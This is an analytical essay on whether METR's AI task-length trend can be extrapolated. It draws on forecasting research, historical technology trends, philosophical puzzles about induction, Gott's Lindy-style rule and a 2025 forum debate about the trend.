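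Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the method to all 3,003 series in M3 and estimated φ from the data. The best fit included damping in 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. These percentages measure fit to past data, not forecast accuracy. Gardner and McKenzie also cite a review that calls the damped trend a benchmark for other methods to beat. Castle and colleagues put damping first among the principles they draw from their own research and the M4 results.

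Gardner and McKenzie attribute the success of damped forecasts to the fact that trends break. In their model, a trend survives each step with probability φ and otherwise gives way to a new one, which may be flat. If a trend has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it has a 73% chance of surviving for three. The damped forecast averages over futures in which the trend continues and futures in which it ends. A forecaster who knows how often similar trends end can therefore damp a trend without knowing what would end it or expecting growth to taper off smoothly.

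Seven yearly steps of task-length data are far too few to estimate the damping parameter φ, so it would have to come from other series, and business series may be poor guides. Farmer and Lafond found that technological progress did not clearly fall short of extrapolated trends up to 11 years ahead, which suggests that technology trends need less damping. But they selected technologies that were improving, which favours persistent trends, so some damping is still reasonable.

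The other difficulty is that the formula shrinks the slope towards zero. After a break, an improving technology may keep improving at a different rate, and the most likely break in METR's series, in 2024, was upwards. A forecaster could instead shrink the recent slope towards the long-run one, which treats the acceleration as real without assuming that it will last. At the recent rate of 89 days per doubling, the horizon would double 12.3 times in three years, and at the long-run rate of 207 days it would double 5.3 times. If φ is 0.8 and applies only to the difference between the two slopes, the forecast is 9.9 doublings.

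Castle and colleagues found that the rankings of forecasting methods could change when they tested the same methods on different stretches of the M3 and M4 data. M4's yearly forecasts went only six years ahead, so its results provide little evidence about damping over ten years or more.

### From cost records to a capability measure

METR's series is short, but that is not by itself a reason to reject extrapolation. It covers seven yearly steps, and Farmer and Lafond used only five for most of their forecasts. They could trust error bars from such short records because they had pooled the errors of 53 technologies and checked the formula against them. A forecaster with a single short series can rely on the same formula only by assuming that the series behaves like those technologies.

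There are several reasons to doubt that AI task length is comparable to the quantities in the hindcasts. Where possible, the hindcasts follow the cost of a fixed unit, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. This is difficult even for costs, and Farmer and Lafond note that a television set from one decade is a different product from one made in another. METR's unit is even less stable, because its tasks change along the series, and so does the relationship between how long they take people and how difficult they are for AI. METR's measure also stopped working at the top of its range, at 16 hours, a problem that none of the hindcasts faced.

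The historical series are also a biased sample. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production. Many of the records come from earlier studies of learning curves, and a large share cover chemicals and come from a 1972 book by a consulting firm. A technology that failed early, or that nobody tracked, is unlikely to appear in such a database. Lafond and colleagues warn that this limits how far their results apply elsewhere. Task length was selected in a similar way, since the chart became famous because it rose so steeply. Some measures rise steeply partly because of luck, and those are likely to rise more slowly afterwards.

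The finding that carries over best to AI task length is that errors grow with forecast distance. Future shocks add up whatever causes them, and a slope estimated from a short record becomes less reliable the further a forecaster extends it. In the M4 competition, only the top two methods had 95% intervals that contained the right share of outcomes, and the University of Nicosia knew of no earlier method that had done so. Earlier methods had considerably underestimated the uncertainty. The first interval a forecaster calculates for task length is therefore likely to be too narrow.

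The usual alternative to extrapolation is expert judgment, which also has a mixed record. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* rates MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthrough technologies as poor, and suggests watching for components that are already improving rapidly, such as computer chips and lasers. Neither example fairly compares experts with trend extrapolation on the same questions. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods, partly because trend forecasts, unlike most expert forecasts, have a known record of errors.

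## Trends that outlasted predictions of their end, and trends that broke

Hindcasts measure how far forecasts miss, but they don't explain why one trend lasts and another breaks. The reasons are easier to trace in five well-known cases. The number of components on a chip and the world's yearly additions of solar power both grew for decades. Record life expectancy passed one supposed ceiling after another before it showed signs of slowing. Airspeed and processor clock speed rose steeply and then almost stopped rising.

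### Components on a chip

In 1965, Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits. These were a new way to put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through just five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Each point was the number of components on the chip that was cheapest per component at the time. Simpler chips cost more per component because they spread the cost of packaging over fewer components, and more complex chips cost more because they were more often faulty.

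The number of components on a chip had been roughly doubling every year. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, from about 50 components to 65,000 in 1975. He gave no reason why the number should double every year, but he argued that no known obstacle would stop it within that time. At the component sizes engineers could already achieve, 65,000 components would need only a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were an inch or more across. Engineering effort could reduce the number of faulty chips, since no law of nature prevented it. Heat would not be a problem either, since smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit of area.

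The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years. That is growth of about 500-fold, half of what was forecast.

Moore himself then predicted the first bend. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three parts.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
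| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | No change in sight |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | No change in sight |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | About 100 | 6.7 | At most another factor of four |
| Total | About 65,000 | 16 | A doubling every two years by 1980 |

Cleverness had contributed the most, largely by filling space that earlier designs left empty, and the newest memory chips had almost no empty space left. The other two sources alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months, close to the two years that Moore suggested. He had no theory of why chips grew or lines shrank at a steady rate, and simply extrapolated both. He could still forecast a change of slope because he knew how little room was left for further gains from cleverness.

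Chip density kept doubling for decades, but this took more and more research effort, which a chart of components against dates does not show. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of 6% to 7% a year over roughly 45 years. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the research staff of the early 1970s would today need about 36 years for a doubling that takes the industry two.

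### Solar power and the official projections

Solar power has a longer record of failed predictions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections of how much solar capacity the world will add each year. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with the capacity actually added each year since 2002. The IEA kept projecting that annual additions would level off, whereas anyone extending the trend would have forecast ever larger additions.

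*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains the pattern in Hoekstra's chart. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected constant yearly installations from there. In 2018, its main scenario had yearly installations declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Installations instead grew, reaching 634 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, according to the IEA.

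The IEA's detailed causal model did worse than extrapolating the trend would have done. The model was a large simulation, developed over more than 20 years and "designed to replicate how energy markets function", according to the agency's website as quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). The same article reports the IEA's defence that its scenarios are not forecasts. That is fair for any single scenario, but it doesn't explain why the misses were nearly all in the same direction.

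Other forecasters also underestimated solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to or well below solar's actual path. The IEA did revise its shorter-range forecasts, sometimes drastically. Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* (2021) reports that the agency's forecast for 2021 was nearly 40% higher than the one it made a year earlier.

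Growth in yearly solar additions then slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects additions to fall by 14% to 547 GW in 2026, which would be the first fall in more than a decade.

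By this time, some forecasts were too high. In early 2025, BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of solar installations in 2026. It cut that figure to 649 GW and then 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), and by the end of November the forecast was down to 556 GW. Plain extrapolation would have done worse. Two more years of growth at the 2024 rate would have brought additions to about 1,040 GW in 2026, whereas SolarPower Europe expects 612 GW.

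The main cause was China's switch from fixed prices for solar power to competitive auctions. China had installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026), and this rush made 2025 look stronger than it was. In the first nine months of 2026, China's new installations fell by 55%, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). In Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026), the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency mainly blames grids that can't carry all the power. Neither cause is a limit on solar panels themselves, which Chinese factories were producing in such excess that most of the factories lost money.

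An analyst could have foreseen the policy change, but only about a year ahead. In December 2025 BloombergNEF did forecast a pullback, but it badly underestimated the size. It is not yet clear whether this is a dip or a plateau. Øvrebø reports that the IEA and BloombergNEF both expect growth to resume in 2027, but to reach only 632 and 658 GW a year, respectively, by 2030, which is about the 2025 level. Similar projections were wrong for two decades, but there was no actual fall to support them until 2026.

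### Record life expectancy

The longest of the five lines covers 160 years. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, plotted the life expectancy of women in whichever country had the highest figure at the time. This record rose by nearly three months a year, from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. A straight line on a linear scale fits the data with an R² of 0.992. They proposed extending the line, which would take the record to 100 in about six decades. In the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, Vaupel argued that the increase had been "so linear it's likely to continue".

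Experts have predicted an end to the rise in life expectancy since at least 1928, when the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach. His figures gave a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, at a time when Americans could expect about 57. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already exceeded that maximum in 1921, with a life expectancy of 65.93 years, but Dublin didn't have the data. In 1990, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that 50-year-olds should not expect to live more than another 35 years without a breakthrough in controlling ageing, but Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

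Oeppen and Vaupel calculate that life expectancy passed such ceilings an average of five years after they were published. That average exaggerates the experts' error because it can include only ceilings that had already been passed, and some of the newer ones had not. Dublin worked carefully, age group by age group, but he explicitly assumed "present knowledge" and no radical innovations, so his ceiling was a limit only on what the medicine of 1928 could achieve.

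The individual causes of the rise in life expectancy were known, but nobody could explain why they should add up to a straight line. Most of the gain came from fewer deaths among the young before 1950, and later from longer survival after 65. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a critical reply from the French demographic institute INED, disputes that the line was straight. It reassesses the data over a longer period and finds that the pace varies with the cause of progress, with life expectancy rising more slowly during the advances against heart disease than during the earlier advances against infections.

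Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, applied several forecasting methods to people born between 1939 and 2000 in high-income countries. They found that life expectancy may rise substantially more slowly for these people than it did for earlier generations. More than half of the slowdown comes from trends in deaths before the age of five. Preventing a child's death adds decades of life, so it raises the average far more than preventing a death at 80, but once few children die there is little left to gain. Because child mortality can't fall below zero, an analyst could have identified this limit long in advance, just as Moore predicted that gains from clever circuit design would run out.

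Andrade and colleagues' result doesn't directly refute Oeppen and Vaupel's 2002 forecast, because they follow whole generations in many countries, while the forecast used the death rates of a single year in the leading country. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* also finds slower gains overall, particularly in Western Europe, but reports that regions of northern Italy, Switzerland and Spain are still raising the record. It notes that many people also thought progress had ended in the 1960s, just before the advances against heart disease.

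### Airspeed

Dozens of flights raised the official airspeed record from 41 km/h in 1906 to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, when the SR-71, an American spy plane, set the record that still stands for crewed jets. The record doubled 6.4 times in those 70 years, or once every 11 years on average. A forecaster who extended this average would have expected aircraft to reach 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, by about 2009.

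*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air they burn. On this account, ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. The post presents this only as its author's understanding, and the part about ramjets is doubtful. The SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed, and the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had already flown twice as fast in 1967.

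The post suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the engines, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next generation, but it names nobody who did either. An engineer could have calculated how hot an aircraft gets at a given speed and which metals survive that heat. But that calculation gives the limit of one design, and earlier designs had limits too. The run of records ended because no faster successor entered service, which an engineer had no way to calculate. One reason for the lack of a successor was that satellites could photograph the same targets.

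### Clock speed

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs through each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 million cycles a second (0.74 MHz) in 1971, and its fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) at the end of 2004. Over that period, clock speed doubled every 32 months on average. Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 processor to reach about 10 GHz, but in 2004 it gave up its plans for a 4 GHz version and turned to putting several processors on one chip. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at just over 6 GHz, and only in short bursts, whereas the old trend would have taken them past 600 GHz.

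Here engineers had a mechanism in the full sense. Moore had already pointed out in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without more power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974. The heat that a chip's switching produces per unit of area is roughly:

D = n · C · V² · f

Here n is the number of transistors per unit of area, C is the capacitance of each one, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every length by a factor of s, n rises by a factor of s² and C falls by a factor of s. They can also divide V by s and multiply f by s. Multiplying these changes, with V squared, gives s² · (1/s) · (1/s²) · s = 1, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

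This stops working if V can't fall any further. By the formula, D then rises by a factor of s² with each step, so a shrink by a factor of 1.4 doubles the heat. By the mid-2000s the voltage had nearly reached that limit, because transistors leak too much current when their switching voltage is very low.

An engineer could therefore have named the limit and its cause in advance, but the date was harder to predict. Intel knew as much as anyone about its own transistors, and it still planned for speeds that it never reached. Speed and the number of components per chip had risen together for over 30 years, and the number of components kept growing after speed stopped rising.

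### Effort, physics and demand

The five cases differ in whether people put in more effort to keep the line going, and in what finally bent it.

| Trend | Effort | What bent the line | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip | More than 18-fold growth in researchers | Physics: no empty space left to fill (mid-1970s) | Yes, and Moore foresaw it |
| Solar additions | Growing factories and public support | Demand: Chinese policy and full grids (2026) | About a year ahead, but not the size |
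| Record life expectancy | New kinds of medicine and public health | Few child deaths left to prevent | The cause, but not the date |
| Airspeed | Successive types of engine, until the 1970s | Cost and lost demand | The limit of a design, but not the lack of a successor |
| Clock speed | Part of the same growing effort as components | Physics: heat (mid-2000s) | The cause, but not the date |

Growing effort was not enough to sustain a trend. Clock speed stalled while chip makers were spending more than ever, because they had reached a physical limit that more researchers could not remove. The airspeed record stopped rising because few people still wanted to pay for faster flight, although it was possible. A physical limit is easier to foresee than a loss of demand, though people have still got the date wrong. A loss of demand is easier to reverse, so solar additions could start growing quickly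 again if grids expand, whereas clock speed has not recovered in 20 years.

Rising effort may also have kept the task-length trend steady, but that effort has grown much faster. The number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law doubled about every 11 years, a pace an industry can maintain for several decades. The compute used to train leading language models doubled every five or six months between GPT-2 and 2025, which cannot continue for nearly as long. The long life of Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that the task-length trend will last for decades, although this difference gives little reason to doubt that it will last a few more years.

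### The trends that people remember

People remember these five trends because they lasted long enough to become famous, while few people plot a trend that broke after four data points. If 1,000 trends start at the same time and each has a 10% chance of breaking every year, about 42 are left after 30 years. A historian who studies only those 42 sees 30 years of steady growth in each and might conclude that trends rarely break. But about 958 have broken, and each survivor still has a 10% chance of breaking in the next year.

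The famous mistakes are just as selectively chosen. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* has a "hall of fame" of forecasts that wrongly predicted a curve would flatten: the solar projections, the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, and United Nations projections of birth rates, which kept assuming that steep declines were about to ease. One could just as easily list forecasts that correctly predicted a bend, starting with Moore's 1975 paper, but neither list would show whether such predictions are more often right or wrong.

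A chart of records can also make progress look smoother than it was. It shows only the best performer at each moment, so it hides the plateau of a technology once another overtakes it. Propeller aircraft reached a limit, but the airspeed record kept rising with jets. Record life expectancy likewise kept rising as gains against heart disease took over from gains against infections. A smooth line is evidence that a successor arrived in time whenever an earlier source of progress leveled off, but the trend will need another successor when the current source does the same. METR's chart is also a record of this kind, which begins with models trained mainly to predict text and ends with reasoning models.

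These cases show that a trend can persist for a very long time without an agreed theory of why it is straight. Record life expectancy did so for 160 years, by Oeppen and Vaupel's reckoning, and Moore's five data points supported a good forecast for ten years. So an extrapolation can succeed without a known mechanism. But no number of famous examples can show how often such trends persist, because nobody has counted the trends that broke before anyone noticed them. Estimating that frequency requires a sample that nobody chose for its outcome. Farmer and Lafond's cost records come closer to that than any set of case histories, despite the selection in them.

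## Arguments about whether a trend needs a known cause

Nobody knows how often trends like METR's break, so much of the dispute is about what to assume without that figure.

### Who has to give a reason

Every forecast assumes that some pattern will continue. A biologist who predicts when bacteria will run out of broth assumes that they will keep eating at the rate they did in earlier flasks. The biologist can justify this with the chemistry of cells, but that chemistry is also a set of regularities that have held so far. So assuming that the future will resemble the past is not a reason to reject METR's trend line. Forecasters who rely on a known mechanism assume the same thing, though about regularities that people have tested more widely.

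No exponential trend can continue forever, but knowing this isn't enough to predict when one will end. Someone who predicts that the trend in AI task length will slow in 2027 has to explain why it won't slow in 2031 instead. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that if people who claim AI will never reach some alarming level think they understand what drives progress, they should produce a model and explain where the existing ones went wrong. If they think nobody understands it, they should explain why they don't expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

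It is fair to ask for a cause from someone who predicts that the trend will bend at a particular date or ceiling. The demand has less force against someone who only has little confidence in the trend, since that person hasn't predicted a bend. A forecaster can widen the error bars without a theory of what will go wrong, as Farmer and Lafond did using only the size of past fluctuations. People who extend the trend to month-long tasks are predicting a date too, so they should also give a reason for trusting the slope that far ahead.

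### Patterns that depend on decisions

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained how a dependable pattern can fail once someone acts on it. Forecasting models of the time implied that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, sellers who see the price of their own product rise can't tell at first whether people want more of it or whether all prices are going up. They respond by producing a little more. Output therefore depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

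output above trend = c · (inflation − expected inflation)

If c is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output by 1%. A statistician who plots several such years finds a steady relationship. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. The relationship was real, but it depended on expectations that the policy changed.

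METR's trend also depends on many company decisions, such as how many chips to buy and how many researchers to hire. Companies made those decisions under particular laws and profit expectations. If investors lose confidence or governments restrict large training runs, companies will decide differently, and the data since 2019 don't show how fast task length would grow then.

Lucas admired the short-term forecasting record of econometric models and thought his argument had "only occasional significance" for it, though he expected large errors in longer forecasts. The models did well over short periods partly because forecasters kept refitting them and shifted an equation up or down after a run of misses. A forecaster who refits METR's trend line after every model release is doing much the same, and can stay close to the data for years even if none of the lines correctly predicts task length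 five years ahead.

Lucas's critique is most damaging when people use the trend line to judge a policy. The line has no variable for chips or laws, so a government can't use it to predict how a cap on training compute would affect task length. Those variables matter less to someone who only wants to know what is likely to happen if companies and governments behave much as they have. A causal model isn't necessarily safer. Lucas was criticising large models with separate equations for consumption, investment and wages, which described causes, but not ones that would stay the same under a new policy.

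### Which pattern to extend

Even if the causes stay the same, a forecaster has to decide what would count as the pattern continuing. In the mid-1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show that data alone can't settle this. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) defines a thing as grue if it is green and was first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and was not observed before that date. Every emerald observed before 2000 was both green and grue, so the evidence supported "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements predicted different colors for emeralds first observed after that.

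An obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition includes a date. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) discusses this objection and two others, that the word needs defining and that it doesn't pick out a natural property. Goodman replied to the objection about dates that someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if first observed before 2000, green if later) would need a date to define "green". The encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry* concludes that a method that lets people extend any regularity they find will support any conclusion.

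The choice of unit for METR's chart raises the same problem. A straight line in log minutes is one way to continue the past. Two other units for the horizon h are:

A = log( h / (1 − h/K) )

B = log( h / (1 + h/M) )

If K and M are both 1,000 hours, the three units differ by about 1% at a horizon of 12 hours and by far less at every earlier point. A past trend that is a straight line in one unit would therefore be measurably indistinguishable from a straight line in the other two. But steady progress in A produces a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, while steady progress in B makes the horizon infinite on a particular date. Each row of the table gives the horizons, in hours, that the three lines predict for the same day.

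| Straight in log minutes | Straight in A | Straight in B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| 167 | 143 | 200 |
| 500 | 333 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | Infinite |

A unit with a built-in ceiling is sometimes the natural choice, even though units A and B look contrived because they contain an arbitrary number of hours, just as "grue" contains an arbitrary date. OpenAI's o3 passed 66% of METR's original tasks in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 75% that November. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% in August 2027. Statisticians know that a share can't exceed 100%, so they avoid such forecasts by converting percentages to log odds, a unit much like A. Nobody knows whether time horizons have a ceiling, so it is unclear which unit is natural for them.

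Choosing the simplest curve doesn't avoid this problem. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that scientists fit the simplest curve to their data points and consider it the most likely until new points count against it. But how simple a curve looks depends on the terms used to describe it. METR's trend, for example, is straight only because the task-length axis is logarithmic.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is a better basis for prediction than "grue" because people have used it, and words like it, in many predictions that came true. The log scale has a similar record in technology, where hindcasts by Farmer and Lafond and by Nagy and colleagues extended trends in the log of cost with known and tolerable errors. That is a decent reason to prefer log minutes to A or B for the next few doublings, but it is weaker than it would be for a cost series, because a task's length in human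 time is not a cost.

### Lindy's law and Gott's rule

Alexander recommends Lindy's law for a forecaster in complete ignorance. Under this law, the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians supposed that a show would last as long again as it had already run. Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and expects it to last another seven "on average". He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

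The figure comes from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Gott assumed that an observer has no reason to think that the present is a special moment in the life of whatever they are observing. They are then as likely to be looking at one point in its life as at any other, so the chance that less than a tenth of its life has passed is one in ten, and so on for every fraction. If a trend has lasted T years and will last at least t more, the part already over is at most T/(T + t) of the whole. So:

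P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

With T = 7 and t = 2, the trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner, which is Alexander's figure. The survival probability is one half when t equals T, so the median remaining life is seven years.

Under Gott's rule, the mean remaining lifetime of a trend is infinite because very long lifetimes, though rare, contribute so much to the average. A trend that has lasted seven years has a 10% chance of lasting at least another 63 and a 1% chance of lasting at least another 693. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) gives the general formulas. If lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of things that last longer than x falls as x^(−c), the mean is finite only when c is above 1, and Gott's rule has c equal to 1.

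The mean remaining life equals the current age only if c is 2. The trend then has a (7/9)², or 60%, chance of lasting two more years and a 40% chance of ending before then. Its median remaining life is 2.9 years. Alexander's post uses both "on average" and "median", but its 22% chance of the trend ending within two years is correct only for the median.

Even the median is a poor point estimate. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* considers the wheeled changing huts that British bathers used for about 185 years from 1735. A forecaster who always assumed that the huts were halfway through their history would have predicted their total lifespan to within 25% only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the period. The same fraction applies to anything with a beginning and an end, because doubling its age gives a figure within 25% of its true lifespan only when it is between 37.5% and 62.5% of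 the way through. Gott's 95% interval for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is nine weeks to 273 years.

### What Gott's rule assumes

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning fails once the observer knows the thing's age. About half the dogs in a large group are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a 14-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 28. For something known to be age T, the chance of reaching T + t is the share of things reaching T that go on to reach T + t, which depends on how lifespans are distributed.

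In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Caves would have won all six bets, but Gott refused them, replying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole group.

Caves found that Gott's rule follows from one particular assumption, that the number of things lasting a given time halves whenever that time doubles. For every 100 trends that last a year, 50 would last two years and 25 would last four. This can happen when some trends are fragile and others robust. The fragile ones break early, so the older a trend is, the more likely it is to be robust. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a study of how long signals from alien technology might last, cites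 the philosopher Toby Ord's view that many different processes make older things likely to last longer, and that this pattern is a useful guide when people know little about lifespans.

If instead every trend had the same 10% risk of breaking each year, a trend's age would not be evidence of how much longer it will last. The chance of a break within two years would be 19% at any age. That is close to Alexander's 22%, but for a two-year-old trend the chance would still be 19%, whereas Gott's rule gives 50%.

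Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best option when nobody can identify a relevant timescale, but thinks people can usually identify one for human activities. For AI, people know roughly how long data centres take to build and how fast spending on them has grown. Alexander also says the law applies only in cases of "true ignorance", and notes that forecasters who model AI progress in detail think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. The 22% is therefore an estimate for someone who doesn't trust those forecasters and has no other evidence.

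### When the clock started

Alexander uses the law to estimate how long a trend will last before it changes shape, and counts the trend's age from its last change. The slope on METR's chart seems to have steepened in 2024. If that counts as a change, the trend was about two years old when he wrote, and under the law it had an even chance of changing again within another two years.

| What the forecaster counts | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
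|---|---|---|
| AI research, since the workshop that named the field in 1956 | 70 years | 3% |
| The trend since GPT-2 in 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The steeper slope since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Total compute used to train leading models | One doubling every five or six months | About 95% |

The last row measures the trend's age by compute used instead of calendar time. The median remaining life is then the time it takes developers to use as much compute again as they have used so far, which is five or six months at the recent pace. Compute is a sensible measure if the trend will end when some resource runs out, because the end then depends on how much of that resource developers have consumed. Years are a better measure if the trend is more likely to end through a recession or a war. To choose between them, a forecaster needs some idea of what could end the trend, although the law was supposed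 to work without that knowledge.

The trend's age also depends on what counts as a change. Counting the roughly twofold change in METR's slope dates the current trend from 2024. The trend is older if the only question is whether growth is still exponential, because that has not clearly changed since the series began. Either definition is legitimate, but a forecaster has to use the age and the slope of the same trend. Extending the 89-day slope while citing seven years of steady progress mixes the two, because that slope dates only from 2024.

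Counting the trend as two years old instead of seven changes the chance of reaching a month-long horizon less than it appears to from the table. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. At 207 days per doubling, a month-long horizon was 2.2 years away, and a seven-year-old trend has a 76% chance of lasting that long. At 89 days per doubling, it was 11 months away, and a two-year-old trend has a 68% chance of lasting that long. The chances are close because the faster trend, though more likely to break in any given month, needs fewer months to reach that horizon.

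The rule gives the chance that the trend's slope will change, but not the direction of the change, and the slope appeared to get steeper in 2024. Even if the slope changes within two years, AI could reach the month-long horizon sooner than the line predicts.

### The 2025 forum dispute

In 2025, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacked people who cited METR's chart as evidence that human-level AI would arrive before 2030. Its first main objection was that the chart's trend line had few points. The second was that the trend implied human-level AI between the middle of 2030 and 2040, because it reached month-long tasks only between late 2028 and early 2031, and important new ideas take people at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctorate. The third was that the line joined two kinds of system, since models without special training in reasoning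 seemed to have levelled off at tasks of a few minutes in 2023.

The post's author also rejected the usual argument for a steeper line, that AI will speed up AI research. If coding assistants were already helping researchers, the measured slope should include their effect. One commenter replied that the assistants weren't yet useful enough to matter, and that research would speed up once AI could reliably do tasks that take a person 12 hours. The author also thought it circular to assume that faster trial and error would lead to human-level AI. The same commenter answered that in about five years, trial and error had taken the field from machines that couldn't talk to machines that could write programs, and that the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected that progress to stop.

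Two *AI 2027* authors pointed out that the scenario, which the post mainly criticised, did not rest mainly on METR's paper for its predictions. One added that the scenario was almost finished before the paper appeared, and that the chart was a slight relief because it pointed to later dates.

In the exchange most relevant to mechanisms, the author had little confidence in the line because they saw no "principled reason" to expect one and some reasons not to. A commenter had no principled reason either, but had noticed that many such relationships in technology lasted longer than expected. Neither gave a count of how often this happens, and the commenter's impression may be skewed because people remember the trends that lasted.

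The author also extrapolated, so the disagreement was over which pattern to extend. The dates of 2030 to 2040 came partly from extending METR's line to longer tasks. In another reply, the author wrote that progress seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years and would stall if that continued.

In 2026, the author added a note to the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" The note doesn't specify which claim was wrong. By January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper, which counts against the post's suggestion of a slowdown. But the objection that a month-long horizon falls short of human-level research doesn't depend on how fast horizons grow.

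### What one good outcome proves

At 207 days per doubling, horizons should have grown about 2.5-fold in nine months, so the sixfold growth was well above the trend line. This outcome supported the expectation of rapid progress more than the calculation, and it does not show that the people who extended the line had the better method.

A single result can favour one method over another, but usually not by much. Caves gives an example from baseball. In 1996, Gott used his rule to predict how long the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would have to wait for another title. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Giving all 30 teams an equal chance each year raises that to 26%. The White Sox won in 2005, which favours the equal-chance method by a factor of 2.6, but someone with good reason to prefer Gott's rule wouldn't need to abandon it because of this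 result.

The same reasoning applies to the forum dispute. If the trend line's defenders had given continued exponential growth a 90% chance over the next year and the sceptics had given it 50%, a year of such growth would favour the defenders by a factor of 1.8. About five such years, each an independent test, would bring the odds to 19 to one. The growth would count more heavily against the sceptics if they had confidently predicted a plateau, as Ge and colleagues came close to doing with their sigmoid.

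A successful forecast deserves even less credit if it was vague. Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the journal *Nature* would keep publishing for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Caves's first paper on the rule, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), points out that anyone could have written such an interval without analysis.

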